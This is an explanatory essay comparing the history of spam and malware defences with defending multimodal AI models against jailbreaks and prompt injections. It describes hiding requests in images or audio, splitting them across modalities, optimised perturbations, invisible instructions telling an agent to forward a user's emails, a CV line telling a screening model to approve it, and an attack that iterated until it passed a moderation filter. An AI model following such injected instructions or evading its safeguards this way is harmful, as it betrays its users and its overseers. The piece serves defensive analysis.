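# What the history of spam and malware suggests for defending multimodal AI models against jailbreaks

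## What spam, malware and cross-modal jailbreaks have in common

Spam is unwanted bulk email, and malware is software that damages, spies on or takes over the computer it runs on. Email providers and antivirus companies have fought them for decades, and attackers have responded to each improvement in defenses with a new disguise. Spammers put their text in pictures once filters got good at detecting spam by its words, and malware authors began rewriting their code for each victim to evade scanners that matched known samples. A similar contest has begun over multimodal AI models, which take in pictures, sound and video as well as text. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, but some users get past the refusals with a photographed note, a recording or a doctored image.

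Spam and malware have been around long enough to show which defences lasted. The same defences may last against attacks on models that read images and sound, since there is some reason to think the histories are alike. *Beyond Text* (2025), a study of attacks through pictures and audio, describes an arms race over typed text that drove attackers to look for other ways in, which is roughly what happened with email. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) borrows a rule from computer security that defenders cannot stay ahead if new attacks need far fewer resources than new defences. The rule applies to all three fields. The paper argues that defenders of language models are in this position, because attacks are much easier to build than defences that work.

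### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Suppose a company sells an AI maths tutor that is meant to give hints but never full answers. A pupil could jailbreak it by asking it to play the author of the answer key and write out the solutions.

A prompt injection is a set of instructions that a third party plants in material a model reads for its user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter doesn't see the line, but the model may follow it.

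Writers use these terms inconsistently. Willison (2024), a programmer and blogger, complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the CV trick "indirect prompt injection" and uses "prompt injection" for a wider class of attacks. The distinction matters because the attacker has a different role in each case. A jailbreaker is the user, so the developer can check the user's identity, count the attempts and close the account. In a prompt injection the user is often the victim, as NIST points out, and closing the recruiter's account would punish the wrong person. Either attack is cross-modal if an image, sound or video carries all or part of it.

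Some comparisons with older security problems are misleading, and David C, who directs platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote his article to argue against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers cured this by sending the commands and the data separately, so that the database can never treat one as the other. Language models have no such separation, because they predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, prefers to compare prompt injection with online scams that target people and keep changing, and Fortune (2025) quotes the company's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Spam and malware are similar to these scams, and the useful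 part of their history is how defenders made them bearable without curing them.

### How a picture or a sound reaches the model

A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Typed text gets there by a short route: software cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and each token has its own vector. Pictures and sounds have no vocabulary, so most multimodal models add an encoder, a separate network that turns pixels or sound waves into vectors describing their content. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the whole process as three operations:

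$$Z_i = E_i(X_i), \qquad Z_{\text{joint}} = f_{\text{fuse}}(Z_1, \dots, Z_n), \qquad Y = g(Z_{\text{joint}})$$

Here $X_i$ is the input in modality $i$ (a form of input or output, such as text or audio), $E_i$ is that modality's encoder, $f_{\text{fuse}}$ combines the encoders' outputs, and $g$ produces the answer $Y$.

The combining step can be very simple. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced an early open model called LLaVA, used one trained matrix $W$ to convert the encoder's image features into vectors of the same length as the word vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls these vectors "visual words", and the language model reads them as if they came before the typed text. One picture can become many such vectors, or image tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives limits from 70 to 1,120, depending on the setting.

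Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes each stage of processing sound. The system samples the recording 16,000 times a second and converts it into a spectrogram, a chart of the strength of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The encoder compresses those columns by a factor of 16, which leaves one vector for every 160 milliseconds. An adapter then maps the vectors into the space the language model uses for words, and the system arranges them in time order with the rest of the input. A ten-second spoken question becomes about 62 vectors.

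If the user types only a request to answer the question in the picture, a safety check on the typed text receives nothing but those harmless words. The question enters the model as vectors. Unless the developer adds a step that transcribes it, the question never exists as characters anywhere in the system, so a list of forbidden phrases has nothing to match.

Some recent models have no separate encoder. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 cuts a picture into squares of 48 by 48 pixels and a recording into 40-millisecond chunks, and a light projection step passes each piece into the language model almost unprocessed. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models combine the different kinds of input from the start. They played the same recordings to Gemma 4 12B and to Inkling-Small, a model from the company Thinking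 Machines, while changing the accompanying text and image. In Gemma, the internal representation of the sound barely changed through the first 12 of 48 layers, so the early layers had learned to act as an encoder. The typed-text check works no better with these models than with models that have separate encoders.

### Four kinds of cross-modal attack

The simplest cross-modal attack presents the same request as a picture of the words or as speech. It uses the same method as image spam and takes no technical skill. It can work because, according to Jain and colleagues, safety training is commonly strongest for text. A model may have learned to read text in images or follow speech without having learned to refuse requests in those forms. The survey cites tests in which harmful requests succeeded at high rates when spoken, and others in which a change of language or accent raised the rate further.

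An attacker can also split a request between modalities so that neither part looks harmful alone. For example, the text might ask how to make "the thing in the photo", which can be identified only from the image. The model combines the two, but a filter that inspects the text and image separately detects nothing harmful in either. With video, an attacker can split the material further, across many frames, and so get past defences that work on single images.

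To make an optimised image or recording, an attacker starts with an ordinary one and uses a computer search to adjust it. Jain and colleagues define the goal as finding the change $\delta$ that makes forbidden output most likely, subject to $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a limit usually small enough that a person would not notice the difference. The search is easiest for someone who has the model's parameters. Others can query the model many times, or develop the attack on one model and try it on another. Open-weight models are useful for this because anyone can download their parameters. Optimising an image or recording takes more work than photographing a note, but the result may be reusable, because researchers have found single images that jailbreak a model for many different requests.

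The last kind of attack uses instructions that the model can perceive but people cannot. These are mostly used for prompt injection, where a person who noticed the text would stop. Fortune describes web pages with invisible text that could tell an AI agent to pass on a user's emails. Audio attacks can use commands too faint or too high for people to hear. Spammers also used invisible text, but they did so to pad messages with innocent words that only the filter would read. Optimised images can carry hidden instructions too, so this kind overlaps with the previous one. Jain and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single image jailbroke a large population of AI agents.

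Researchers know much more about image jailbreaks than about audio jailbreaks. That survey tabulates experiments from 65 works, of which 58 involve images or video and nine involve audio. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) adds that the audio studies use such different models, prompts and attack budgets that it is hard to tell which weaknesses are specific to audio.

### Four families of defence

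The oldest family of defenses inspects content. An email filter scores the words in a message. An antivirus scanner compares a file with signatures, stored patterns that each identify one known piece of malware. AI developers run a second model that classifies the user's prompt or the main model's answer as harmful or not. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is similar, since the model then responds based on what the request contains.

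Behaviour-based defences monitor or limit what happens after an input arrives, regardless of what the input looked like. A mail provider can freeze an account that suddenly sends thousands of messages an hour. Antivirus software can halt a program that starts encrypting every document on the disk, even if nobody has seen its code before. For AI, David C takes from a public exchange between Willison and another developer the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have access only to tools the stranger could use.

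Defenders can also judge the source. Mail servers consult blocklists of addresses known for spam, and operating systems warn before opening a program from an unknown publisher. NIST's list of measures for AI services includes identity checks on users or organisations and bans for those who appear malicious.

Economic defences try to make attacks more expensive or less profitable. Banks can refuse to process card payments for shops advertised in spam, and a company with good backups can decline to pay the ransom when malware locks its files. In the nearest AI example, ITPro quotes OpenAI's hope to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation" by using automated search to find new attacks before criminals do. This defence is weaker because it makes attacks more expensive without reducing the profit from a successful one.

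AI research has not covered the four evenly. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for text and image models, sorts defences into those that alter the prompt, those that evaluate the output and those that retrain the model. It has no category for reputation or economics.

### False positives

A false positive is a harmless message, file or request that a defence blocks. Every filter produces some, and they become a serious problem when attacks are rare. In an invented example, a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter catches 99% of attacks but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. The filter blocks 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests, so about 99 of every 100 requests it blocks are harmless.

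Loosening the filter lets more attacks through, and tightening it blocks more honest requests. No setting removes both errors as long as some attacks closely resemble honest requests. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) used one copy of a language model to guard another copy of the same model. The guard was very effective against some jailbreaks, including one that succeeded about 60% of the time without it. But in another case GPT-5, acting as the guard, missed a jailbreak that asked about extortion in historical contexts, judging the request to be academic. A guard strict enough to catch that prompt would also have turned away historians.

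Reputation and behaviour checks also produce false positives, as when a blocklist catches an innocent server or a monitor halts a legitimate backup program. Pictures and sound create more ways for a filter to misjudge an honest user, such as by misinterpreting a blurred photograph or a strong accent.

### The three contests compared

| | Spam | Malware | Cross-modal attacks on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
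| What reads the payload | A person | A computer | The model |
| What the attacker gains | Sales, or money and passwords from the deceived | Money, data or control of the machine | Jailbreak: the forbidden answer. Prompt injection: the user's data, or an action in the user's name |
| What feedback the attacker gets | Slow and partial: replies, clicks, test accounts | Good: the attacker can run the scanner privately first | Jailbreak: the model's reply, within seconds. Prompt injection: often little from the victim, but the attacker can rehearse on a similar model |
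| Whether one success is enough | Rarely: bulk spam needs many readers | Often, against a valuable target | Depends on the request: one dangerous answer or one stolen mailbox may be enough |

The comparison is weakest where these rows differ. Spammers could distort an image only so far, because customers still had to be able to read it. Malware can look like anything as long as it still runs. A jailbreak image has to be legible only to the model, so the attacker may have more freedom than a spammer did, unless the disguise also makes the model's answer worse. The defender's filter has to be able to read anything the model can.

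Feedback can help both attackers and defenders. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine a prompt injection, and he advises developers to log failed tool calls, which may expose an attack while it is still being tested. This works only if the attacker tests on the defender's own system, because testing on a downloaded model leaves no failed calls for the defender to find.

How good a defence has to be depends on the last row. An inbox is pleasant to use if the filter stops 99 spam messages in 100. Stopping 99 jailbreak attempts in 100 would not be enough if the hundredth produced usable instructions for a weapon. Most jailbreaks are far less serious, and the company with the maths tutor can tolerate a few pupils getting the worked solutions.

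## The case for content filters that keep learning

Content filters have worked best against spam, where engineers retrained them on whatever had just got through and combined many weak signals, so a spammer who beat one still had to beat the others. The case for using filters on AI models rests on these two practices. If they carry over, developers could train a filter on a successful jailbreak soon after it appears, and an attacker who fooled one check by hiding a request in a picture would still have to get past the others.

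*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) argues that content filters should work because spammers can change their addresses and hijack new mail servers, but they can't give up the sales pitch, which a filter can recognise. Similarly, jailbreakers can disguise a request in any way the model can still follow, but the attack fails unless the answer contains the forbidden help, and a filter can check the answer as well as the request.

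### From fixed phrases to word probabilities

The simplest filter looks for fixed strings. Graham, a programmer, began by spending about six months writing rules like this. Filtering on the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives. But the last few per cent of spam proved very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

Checksums avoid the false positives. A checksum is a short number computed from a message, and identical messages give identical numbers. Networks such as Razor, Pyzor and DCC let mail servers share the checksums of known spam, so once a few servers have reported a message, the rest can block it. Legitimate mail almost never matches. But in the basic form of the method, a spammer can get a new number by changing one character, and Graham predicted that if checksums became a serious obstacle, spammers would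 start assembling each message from interchangeable phrases.

A Bayesian filter works out its own rules from examples. Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, credits two papers from a 1998 conference as the first on the subject, but his 2002 essay gives the whole method in a few lines of code. He took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 honest ones and counted how often each word appeared in each pile. If a word appears $b$ times in $n_b$ spam messages and $g$ times in $n_g$ honest ones, its spam probability is

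$$p = \frac{b/n_b}{b/n_b + 2g/n_g}$$

The 2 deliberately biases the filter by counting each use of a word in legitimate messages twice, which lowers the spam probability of words that legitimate senders sometimes use. A word that appears 40 times in 4,000 spam messages and five times in 4,000 legitimate ones gets a spam probability of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025), or 0.8. Graham kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99 and gave words new to the filter a probability of 0.4, which leans slightly toward legitimate.

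When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them:

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)}$$

Three words from a real spam message in Graham's essay show how this works. "Guarantee" has a spam probability of 0.976, "prices" has 0.936, and "perl", a programming language, has 0.01. The first two words alone give 0.9135 / (0.9135 + 0.0015), or 0.998. Adding "perl" lowers the result to 0.00914 / (0.00914 + 0.00152), or about 0.86. Graham's filter blocks anything above 0.9, so if it had only these words to go on, one innocent word would let the message through.

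The formula treats words as independent pieces of evidence, even though a message that mentions prices is more likely than most to mention a guarantee. Linux Journal's *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* describes a revision that combines the words differently and corrects for rare ones. On Graham's own mail, even the crude version missed fewer than five spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate messages. But that filter was trained on the mail of the one person who used it, so the result is weak evidence of how well a filter shared by millions of people would work.

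Graham compared most earlier techniques to pesticides that breed resistant insects. He was more hopeful about Bayesian filters because they "evolve with the spam". A spammer who replaces an "o" with a zero in a blocked word gets past a filter that uses a fixed list of strings. A Bayesian filter that retrains on the new spam soon treats the odd spelling as stronger evidence of spam than the original word, because honest people hardly ever write it.

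### Good words and retraining

The message with "perl" in it got past Graham's filter by luck, because it was full of programmers' words and Graham writes software. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested how easily a spammer could do the same thing on purpose. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or honest mail. One was a naive Bayes filter, similar to Graham's. The other, a maximum entropy filter, also adds up a weight for each word but sets the weights differently. They worked out how many innocent words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

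Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had used the trick so often that the filters had learned to recognize it. Words that are common in news reports or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better, and 112 of them were enough to get past a naive Bayes filter and 149 to get past a maximum entropy filter. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones got through needed even fewer words. About 62,000 tests reduced the number to 29 for naive Bayes, and about 69,000 reduced it to nine for maximum entropy. A shorter search of three or four thousand tests found lists of 59 and 20 words, respectively.

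Lowd and Meek then retrained the filters on spam that carried the added words. Before retraining, the attack had cut the spam the filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. Afterwards the filters blocked about as much as before the attack, and slightly more in three cases out of four. This is the best direct evidence for retraining from the spam years, though Lowd and Meek call it preliminary, and they did not repeat the search for good words against the retrained filters. A spammer who ran a new search would presumably get through again for a while. Their conclusion depends on the filter being faster than the spammer, which they "assume (and hope!)" is the case.

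Learning from incoming mail also lets attackers influence what a filter learns. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed attempts to corrupt filters by feeding them misleading messages. In one of the studies it covered, the poisoned filter became more likely to classify any message as spam, which led to false positives. That study suggested ignoring common words and treating as neutral any word an attacker could easily guess.

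### Spam moves into pictures

A Bayesian filter can't read words in a picture. Spammers knew this early, and the picture trick is the first entry in the catalogue of spammers' methods that Graham-Cumming began in January 2003 (*The rise and rise of image-based spam*, 2006). It stayed rare for two more years. IronPort, which sold email filters, found that images appeared in 1% of spam in June 2005 and 16% in June 2006. By late July its figure was 21%, according to a wire report, *Image spam grows to 20 percent of spam* (2006). Sophos, another security company, saw 40% on some days that year, and a third provider reported that the share was typically 20–40%, with peaks of 95%. The figures all rose quickly, though they aren't quite comparable because each company counted the mail that reached its own systems.

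The first spam images were plain ones that emails loaded from websites. When mail programs began blocking remote images by default, spammers switched to attachments. Filters could then compute a checksum, or hash, of the attached file and block every copy. Spammers responded with software that gave each copy a different size, colour, background or font, or just added a few random pixels, so that no two copies had the same hash.

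In early 2006 volunteers wrote plug-ins for SpamAssassin, a free and widely used spam filter, to read the text in images by optical character recognition (OCR). By then spammers were cutting images into pieces and having the email reassemble them on screen, so that no single file held a whole word. They also drew random lines through the text. Some used lettering so distorted that people could hardly read it either, which Graham-Cumming thought was why that trick died out. In August animated images appeared, with frames of noise flashing for milliseconds around the one frame that carried the advert. A filter could easily find the real frame because it was the one that stayed on screen. Spammers then split the advert's pixels between two transparent frames, neither readable alone, and the developers of the OCR plug-in changed it to merge the frames before reading them.

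*Fighting image spam* (Edge, 2006) described one round of the contest between spammers and filter developers as it happened. The developers of one OCR plug-in added fuzzy matching to catch deliberate misspellings in the images. When spammers put a light "snow" of specks behind the text, the developers had the plug-in remove small specks before reading. Edge suspected that the spammers were testing their messages on SpamAssassin before sending them. A reader proposed in the comments that the OCR output go straight to the Bayesian filter, since misreadings such as "INVESToR" would themselves become strong signs of spam. One of the plug-in's developers replied that the misreadings varied too much with font and colour for that to work.

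Other defenders stopped trying to read the text in images. One SpamAssassin plug-in checked only an image's dimensions and raised an email's spam score if the image covered more than 180,000 pixels. Commercial filters checked the colour palette, the compression ratio and whether the image was animated. Graham-Cumming thought the disguises themselves could help identify spam, as odd spellings had in text. People rarely send friends pictures of text covered in coloured specks. In November 2006 he judged that the filters were coping, relying partly on vendors' claims. Image spam later declined, but the economics of the stock scams it mostly advertised may explain the decline better than the filters do.

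### What the rest of the filter caught

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, measured how much a disguise gained the spammer. They took 1,779 spam emails with images that had reached their own mailboxes between July 2006 and February 2007, and replaced each image with one they had made. The starting image held clean text with several words from the OCR module's list. They then disguised it in three ways, all copied from real spam:

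- random colours for the text and the background
- letters shifted up and down over a background of coloured shapes
- thin lines in the background colour that cut the letters into pieces

Each disguise came in ten strengths, and people could still read the strongest.

The OCR module recognised every clean image but none with the strongest random colours or the strongest cut letters. It still recognised about 66% of the images with shifted letters. Even when the OCR module failed, the whole filter caught between 75% and 90% of the emails with all its other rules running.

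SpamAssassin gives points for each sign of spam and blocks any message that scores more than 5. Its OCR module, which reads text in images, adds 3 points if it finds a listed word. Suppose, with invented scores for the other rules, that a message gets 2.5 points because its sender is on a blocklist, 2 from the Bayesian module and 1 for a malformed header. It scores 8.5 if the OCR module can read the image and 5.5 if the spammer disguises it, so the filter blocks it either way. The disguise only works if the spammer also avoids another rule. If the sender weren't on a blocklist, for example, the message would score 6 with the readable image and 3 with the disguised one, which would get through. The scoring also protects legitimate mail, because a listed word in an image isn't enough to block a message by itself.

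For a second experiment the team put the real images back and added 253 emails with more than one image each. They ran the filter with different sets of rules, and it caught these shares of the spam:

| Rules running | Without OCR | With OCR |
|---|---|---|
| Neither network rules nor Bayesian module | 31.6% | 41.3% |
| Network rules only | 46.2% | 51.4% |
| Bayesian module only | 70.3% | 78.4% |
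| Both | 80.8% | 86.8% |

The OCR module recognised about a quarter of the real image spam. The other rules had already caught most of that, so with everything running, the module changed the outcome for only 6% of the emails.

The network rules look up outside information, such as whether a sender is on a blocklist. Used alone, they did clearly better than the Bayesian module on the artificial images, but the Bayesian module did far better on the real images. This reversal is puzzling because the emails were nearly the same in both experiments, and Biggio and colleagues don't explain it. In both experiments, however, the two together did better than either one alone, which supports combining signals.

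The study did not measure false positives, which is a serious gap because a filter that blocked all mail would have scored 100%. It is also weaker evidence for retraining than it looks, because the Bayesian module had learned from spam that arrived up to June 2006 and the test emails came later. The filter held up against emails it had not seen because it combined rules.

Biggio and colleagues concluded that OCR was most useful against phishing, where the email has to look as clean as a real bank's. For other image spam, they recommended software that detects obscured text without reading it. They also suggested running the slow OCR step only on messages that the faster rules had let through.

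### Filters for jailbreaks

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed tests of a learned filter against jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a written list of rules, called a constitution, that names content to block, such as advice on purifying restricted chemicals, and similar content to allow, such as school chemistry. A model without safety training then wrote questions and answers of both kinds. The team translated and paraphrased these and put them into known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers were trained on the same content in many forms.

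Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new training examples before anyone attacks, whereas Graham's filter could learn about a new kind of spam only after some had arrived. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers improved with more training data and, in general, with more kinds of disguise in that data.

The 2025 design used two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked the model's answer as it was generated and could stop it partway. The team tested each layer on a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system. With safety training alone, about 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the prompt classifier reduced that to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

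Those prompts came from a bounty programme in which about 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 a report. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. But the prototype they attacked refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which would have made it useless as a product. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. It blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The bounty participants had not attacked this version, so the evidence for the usable filter was weaker than the evidence for the prototype. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bounty programme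 against the first generation turned up one universal jailbreak.

### Judging the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways past the 2025 design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a request through a long, harmless-looking text and have the model put them together. An attacker could also have the model answer in code, using innocent names for dangerous substances, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the question. These attacks resemble cross-modal ones that split a request between text and image. The disguises also made the model's answers worse, but by very different amounts, and the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that reduce answer quality less.

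Their fix was an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the question. They invited people to attack both designs and counted the serious flaws. A flaw was serious if a single attack got more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 such flaws in the old pair of classifiers over 695,000 queries, and two in the exchange classifier over 226,000. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because a larger model had to read every answer.

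Anthropic reduced the computation needed by using a two-stage cascade. A small classifier checks all traffic and sends anything suspicious, about 10% of it, to a larger classifier that makes the decision. The small classifier can flag too much, because a false alarm at this stage uses some computing time but doesn't annoy a user. Biggio and colleagues had proposed a similar way to save computation in spam filtering, but their slow check would have examined the messages that the fast rules had let through. In Anthropic's cascade, the larger classifier never checks what the small one lets through, so it can't catch an attack that the first stage misses. The team therefore set the first stage to flag the vast majority of the attacks they had on file.

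The last version replaced the small classifier with an activation probe. As a language model writes, it computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ holds the activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are the learned weights, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A naive Bayes spam filter computes a similar sum, using words instead of activations. In training, the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not count as harm. The probe adds little computation because the model already computes the activations. For one 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate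 classifier.

The probe and the separate classifier also tended to make different mistakes. Their scores agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, and averaging them worked better than using either alone. These measurements support the old argument for combining signals. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the classifier. For that traffic, the decision depends on both scores.

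| System | Added computing cost (old pair = 100) | Serious flaws found | Attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe with classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The flaw counts are small enough for luck to matter. At the old system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four serious flaws, so finding only two is weak evidence of improvement. The three newer systems together provide stronger evidence, with eight flaws in 993,000 queries where the old rate would have produced about 19. But the trials differed. For the last two systems, the team raised the top bounty to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with marking guides, which should have helped them. It also replaced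 four of the eight target questions, and the new ones may have been harder or easier.

The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning in December 2025, with the filter running in the background. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would refuse about 500 of them, while the invented filter in the earlier example wrongly blocked 9,999. Anthropic presents the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. That figure slightly overstates the improvement, because the team's rebuilt version of the old pair refused only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The filter also covers only weapons capable of mass casualties, and most people never ask about anything close to that, so the wrongful refusals fall on those who do. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives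 rose more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, and the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did.

Cunningham and colleagues report that no tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. About 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system produced no universal jailbreak. The researchers also warn that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks. During the 2025 trial, for instance, an error let testers see up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it.

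None of this shows how well the filters would work against images or sound. Some of the 2025 testers tried putting text in images, but the main results don't separate those attempts from the rest, and Cunningham and colleagues report no tests with images or audio. There are reasons for optimism. If the model replies in text, a classifier can check the reply whatever form the question took. The probe needs no transcript because it uses the model's own activations, which a picture affects as much as a sentence does. But only a test could show whether a probe trained on typed conversations would detect a dangerous request in a photograph.

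### Learning from attacks that nobody reports

Anthropic's classifiers learn mostly from invented examples. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested updating defences with real attacks soon after they appear. It took a few observed examples of each jailbreak strategy, generated more from them and compared five ways of updating a defence. One used text patterns, much like the fixed strings of the first spam filters. Another retrained the guard, a separate model that screens prompts. Retraining the guard reduced successful attacks the most, worked best against variants it had not seen and had the least effect on harmless requests. Most of the methods worked better with more examples.

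The developer first has to get those examples, which was easier for spam filters because people who receive spam don't want it and have a reason to report it. Graham proposed a "delete-as-spam" button that would let every user label spam for the filter, and Lowd and Meek's half a million labels came from Hotmail users who had volunteered. A jailbreaker who gets the forbidden answer has no reason to report it. Developers have to find successful jailbreaks themselves, pay people to report them, or wait until someone boasts about one in public. Prompt injection is a little closer to spam because victims would gladly report it, but they can only report attacks they notice.

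Many companies that build products on language models will use a ready-made filter rather than train their own. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six of these filters against published text jailbreaks, using 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Almost every kind of attack could be detected by at least one filter. They conclude that earlier studies probably exaggerated the danger because they attacked models without filters.

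That finding should be treated with caution because one of the six, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless request. Among the others, LlamaGuard caught 96% of the harmful requests when they came without a jailbreak, and blocked 6% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model acting as a filter, caught 99% and blocked 14%. These false positive rates are far higher than 0.05%, but the harmless requests closely resembled the harmful ones, such as a request for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology, and ordinary traffic contains few of those.

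The filters also missed different attacks. When an attack hid the request inside program code, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged at most 10% of the prompts, while o3 flagged at least 97%. A developer could run a cheap filter on everything and a better one on doubtful cases, as Anthropic does, although o3 cost about one cent per conversation.

Most of the attacks in the study were designed without regard to the filters. Xin and colleagues also let one attack check each attempt against OpenAI's moderation filter and revise it until it passed. Its success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% with no filter.

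## The case that matching content falls behind

The attack that kept revising its prompts succeeded against OpenAI's filter. Critics of content filters expect this result whenever the attacker can easily change how a payload looks without changing what it does, and the defender recognises payloads by how they look. The defender can't block a new version until it has seen that version or something similar, so it is always late. Retraining shortens the delay but doesn't remove it.

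Malware meets the first condition more fully than spam does, because no person has to be able to read it.

### Signatures and the ways around them

An antivirus signature is typically a short run of bytes that appears in every copy of one virus and, ideally, in no ordinary program. An analyst gets a sample of the virus, picks the run and adds it to a database, and every customer's scanner then searches files for it. Someone has to encounter the virus before the analyst can get a sample. This hardly mattered around 1990, because new viruses appeared about once a week.

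*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) described the weakness of matching content before there was much of an antivirus industry. Cohen's example virus had the number 1234567 as its first line, and his example scanner refused to run any program that began that way. He pointed out that an attacker who knew this could change the line to 123456. He also sketched a virus that inserted random, harmless statements into each new copy of itself, so that nobody would have to make the change by hand.

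Virus writers first encrypted the body of the virus under a key that changed from copy to copy, which left no fixed run of bytes in the body for scanners to match. But a computer can't run encrypted code, so each copy also needed a short unencrypted decryptor, and scanners looked for that instead. The writers then varied the decryptor too, using different instructions with the same effect. This made the malware polymorphic, meaning that its stored form changed with each copy while its function stayed the same. In the early 1990s a virus writer known as Dark Avenger packaged the technique as a "mutation engine" that other people could attach to their own viruses, and after that disguising a virus took little skill.

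Polymorphic viruses still had the same body under their encryption. Scanners could run a suspect program briefly in a simulated computer, wait for it to decrypt itself and match the body as before. Metamorphic viruses had no fixed body because they rewrote all of their code at each infection. One of the best known was Zmist, which Ferrie and Ször (2001) analysed in *Zmist Opportunities*. Zmist's author, a Russian who called himself Zombie, had just published a magazine with an article titled "Undetectable Virus Technology".

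Metamorphic code is hard to write, and commercial packers offered an easier way to disguise malware. A packer compresses or encrypts a finished program and adds a little code that restores it when the program starts. A malware author can repack the same program for each victim and get a new file every time without writing new code. Legitimate software companies also use packers, to make downloads smaller or to hinder copying, so a scanner that blocked every packed program would have many false positives.

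Some invented numbers show why a list of signatures can't keep up. Suppose a program has 20 places where its author can choose among four equivalent ways of writing a step. The number of versions is

$$4^{20} = 2^{40} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$$

At 16 bytes each, a list of signatures for every version of this one invented program would fill about 17.6 terabytes. Finding one more such place takes the author a few minutes and makes the list four times as long. AV-TEST, a German testing institute, has for several years reported more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. At that rate, a laboratory would need about 6,700 years to collect every version of the invented program.

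Most of those 450,000 files are presumably variants of a much smaller number of programs, so a sensible analyst would look for something that all the variants of a program share instead of handling each file separately.

### What the impossibility proofs show

An ideal detector would need no list at all, because it could work out from any program's code whether the program was a virus. Cohen proved that nobody can build one that is always right. His argument has the same form as Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop:

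1. Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, D, which reads any program and correctly reports whether it is a virus.
2. Write a program P that contains a copy of D and runs it on P's own code.
3. If D reports that P is a virus, P stops without infecting anything. P is then not a virus, so D was wrong.
4. If D reports that P is harmless, P infects other programs. P is then a virus, so D was wrong again.

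D must therefore give a wrong answer about P or no answer at all, and the supposed perfect detector can't exist.

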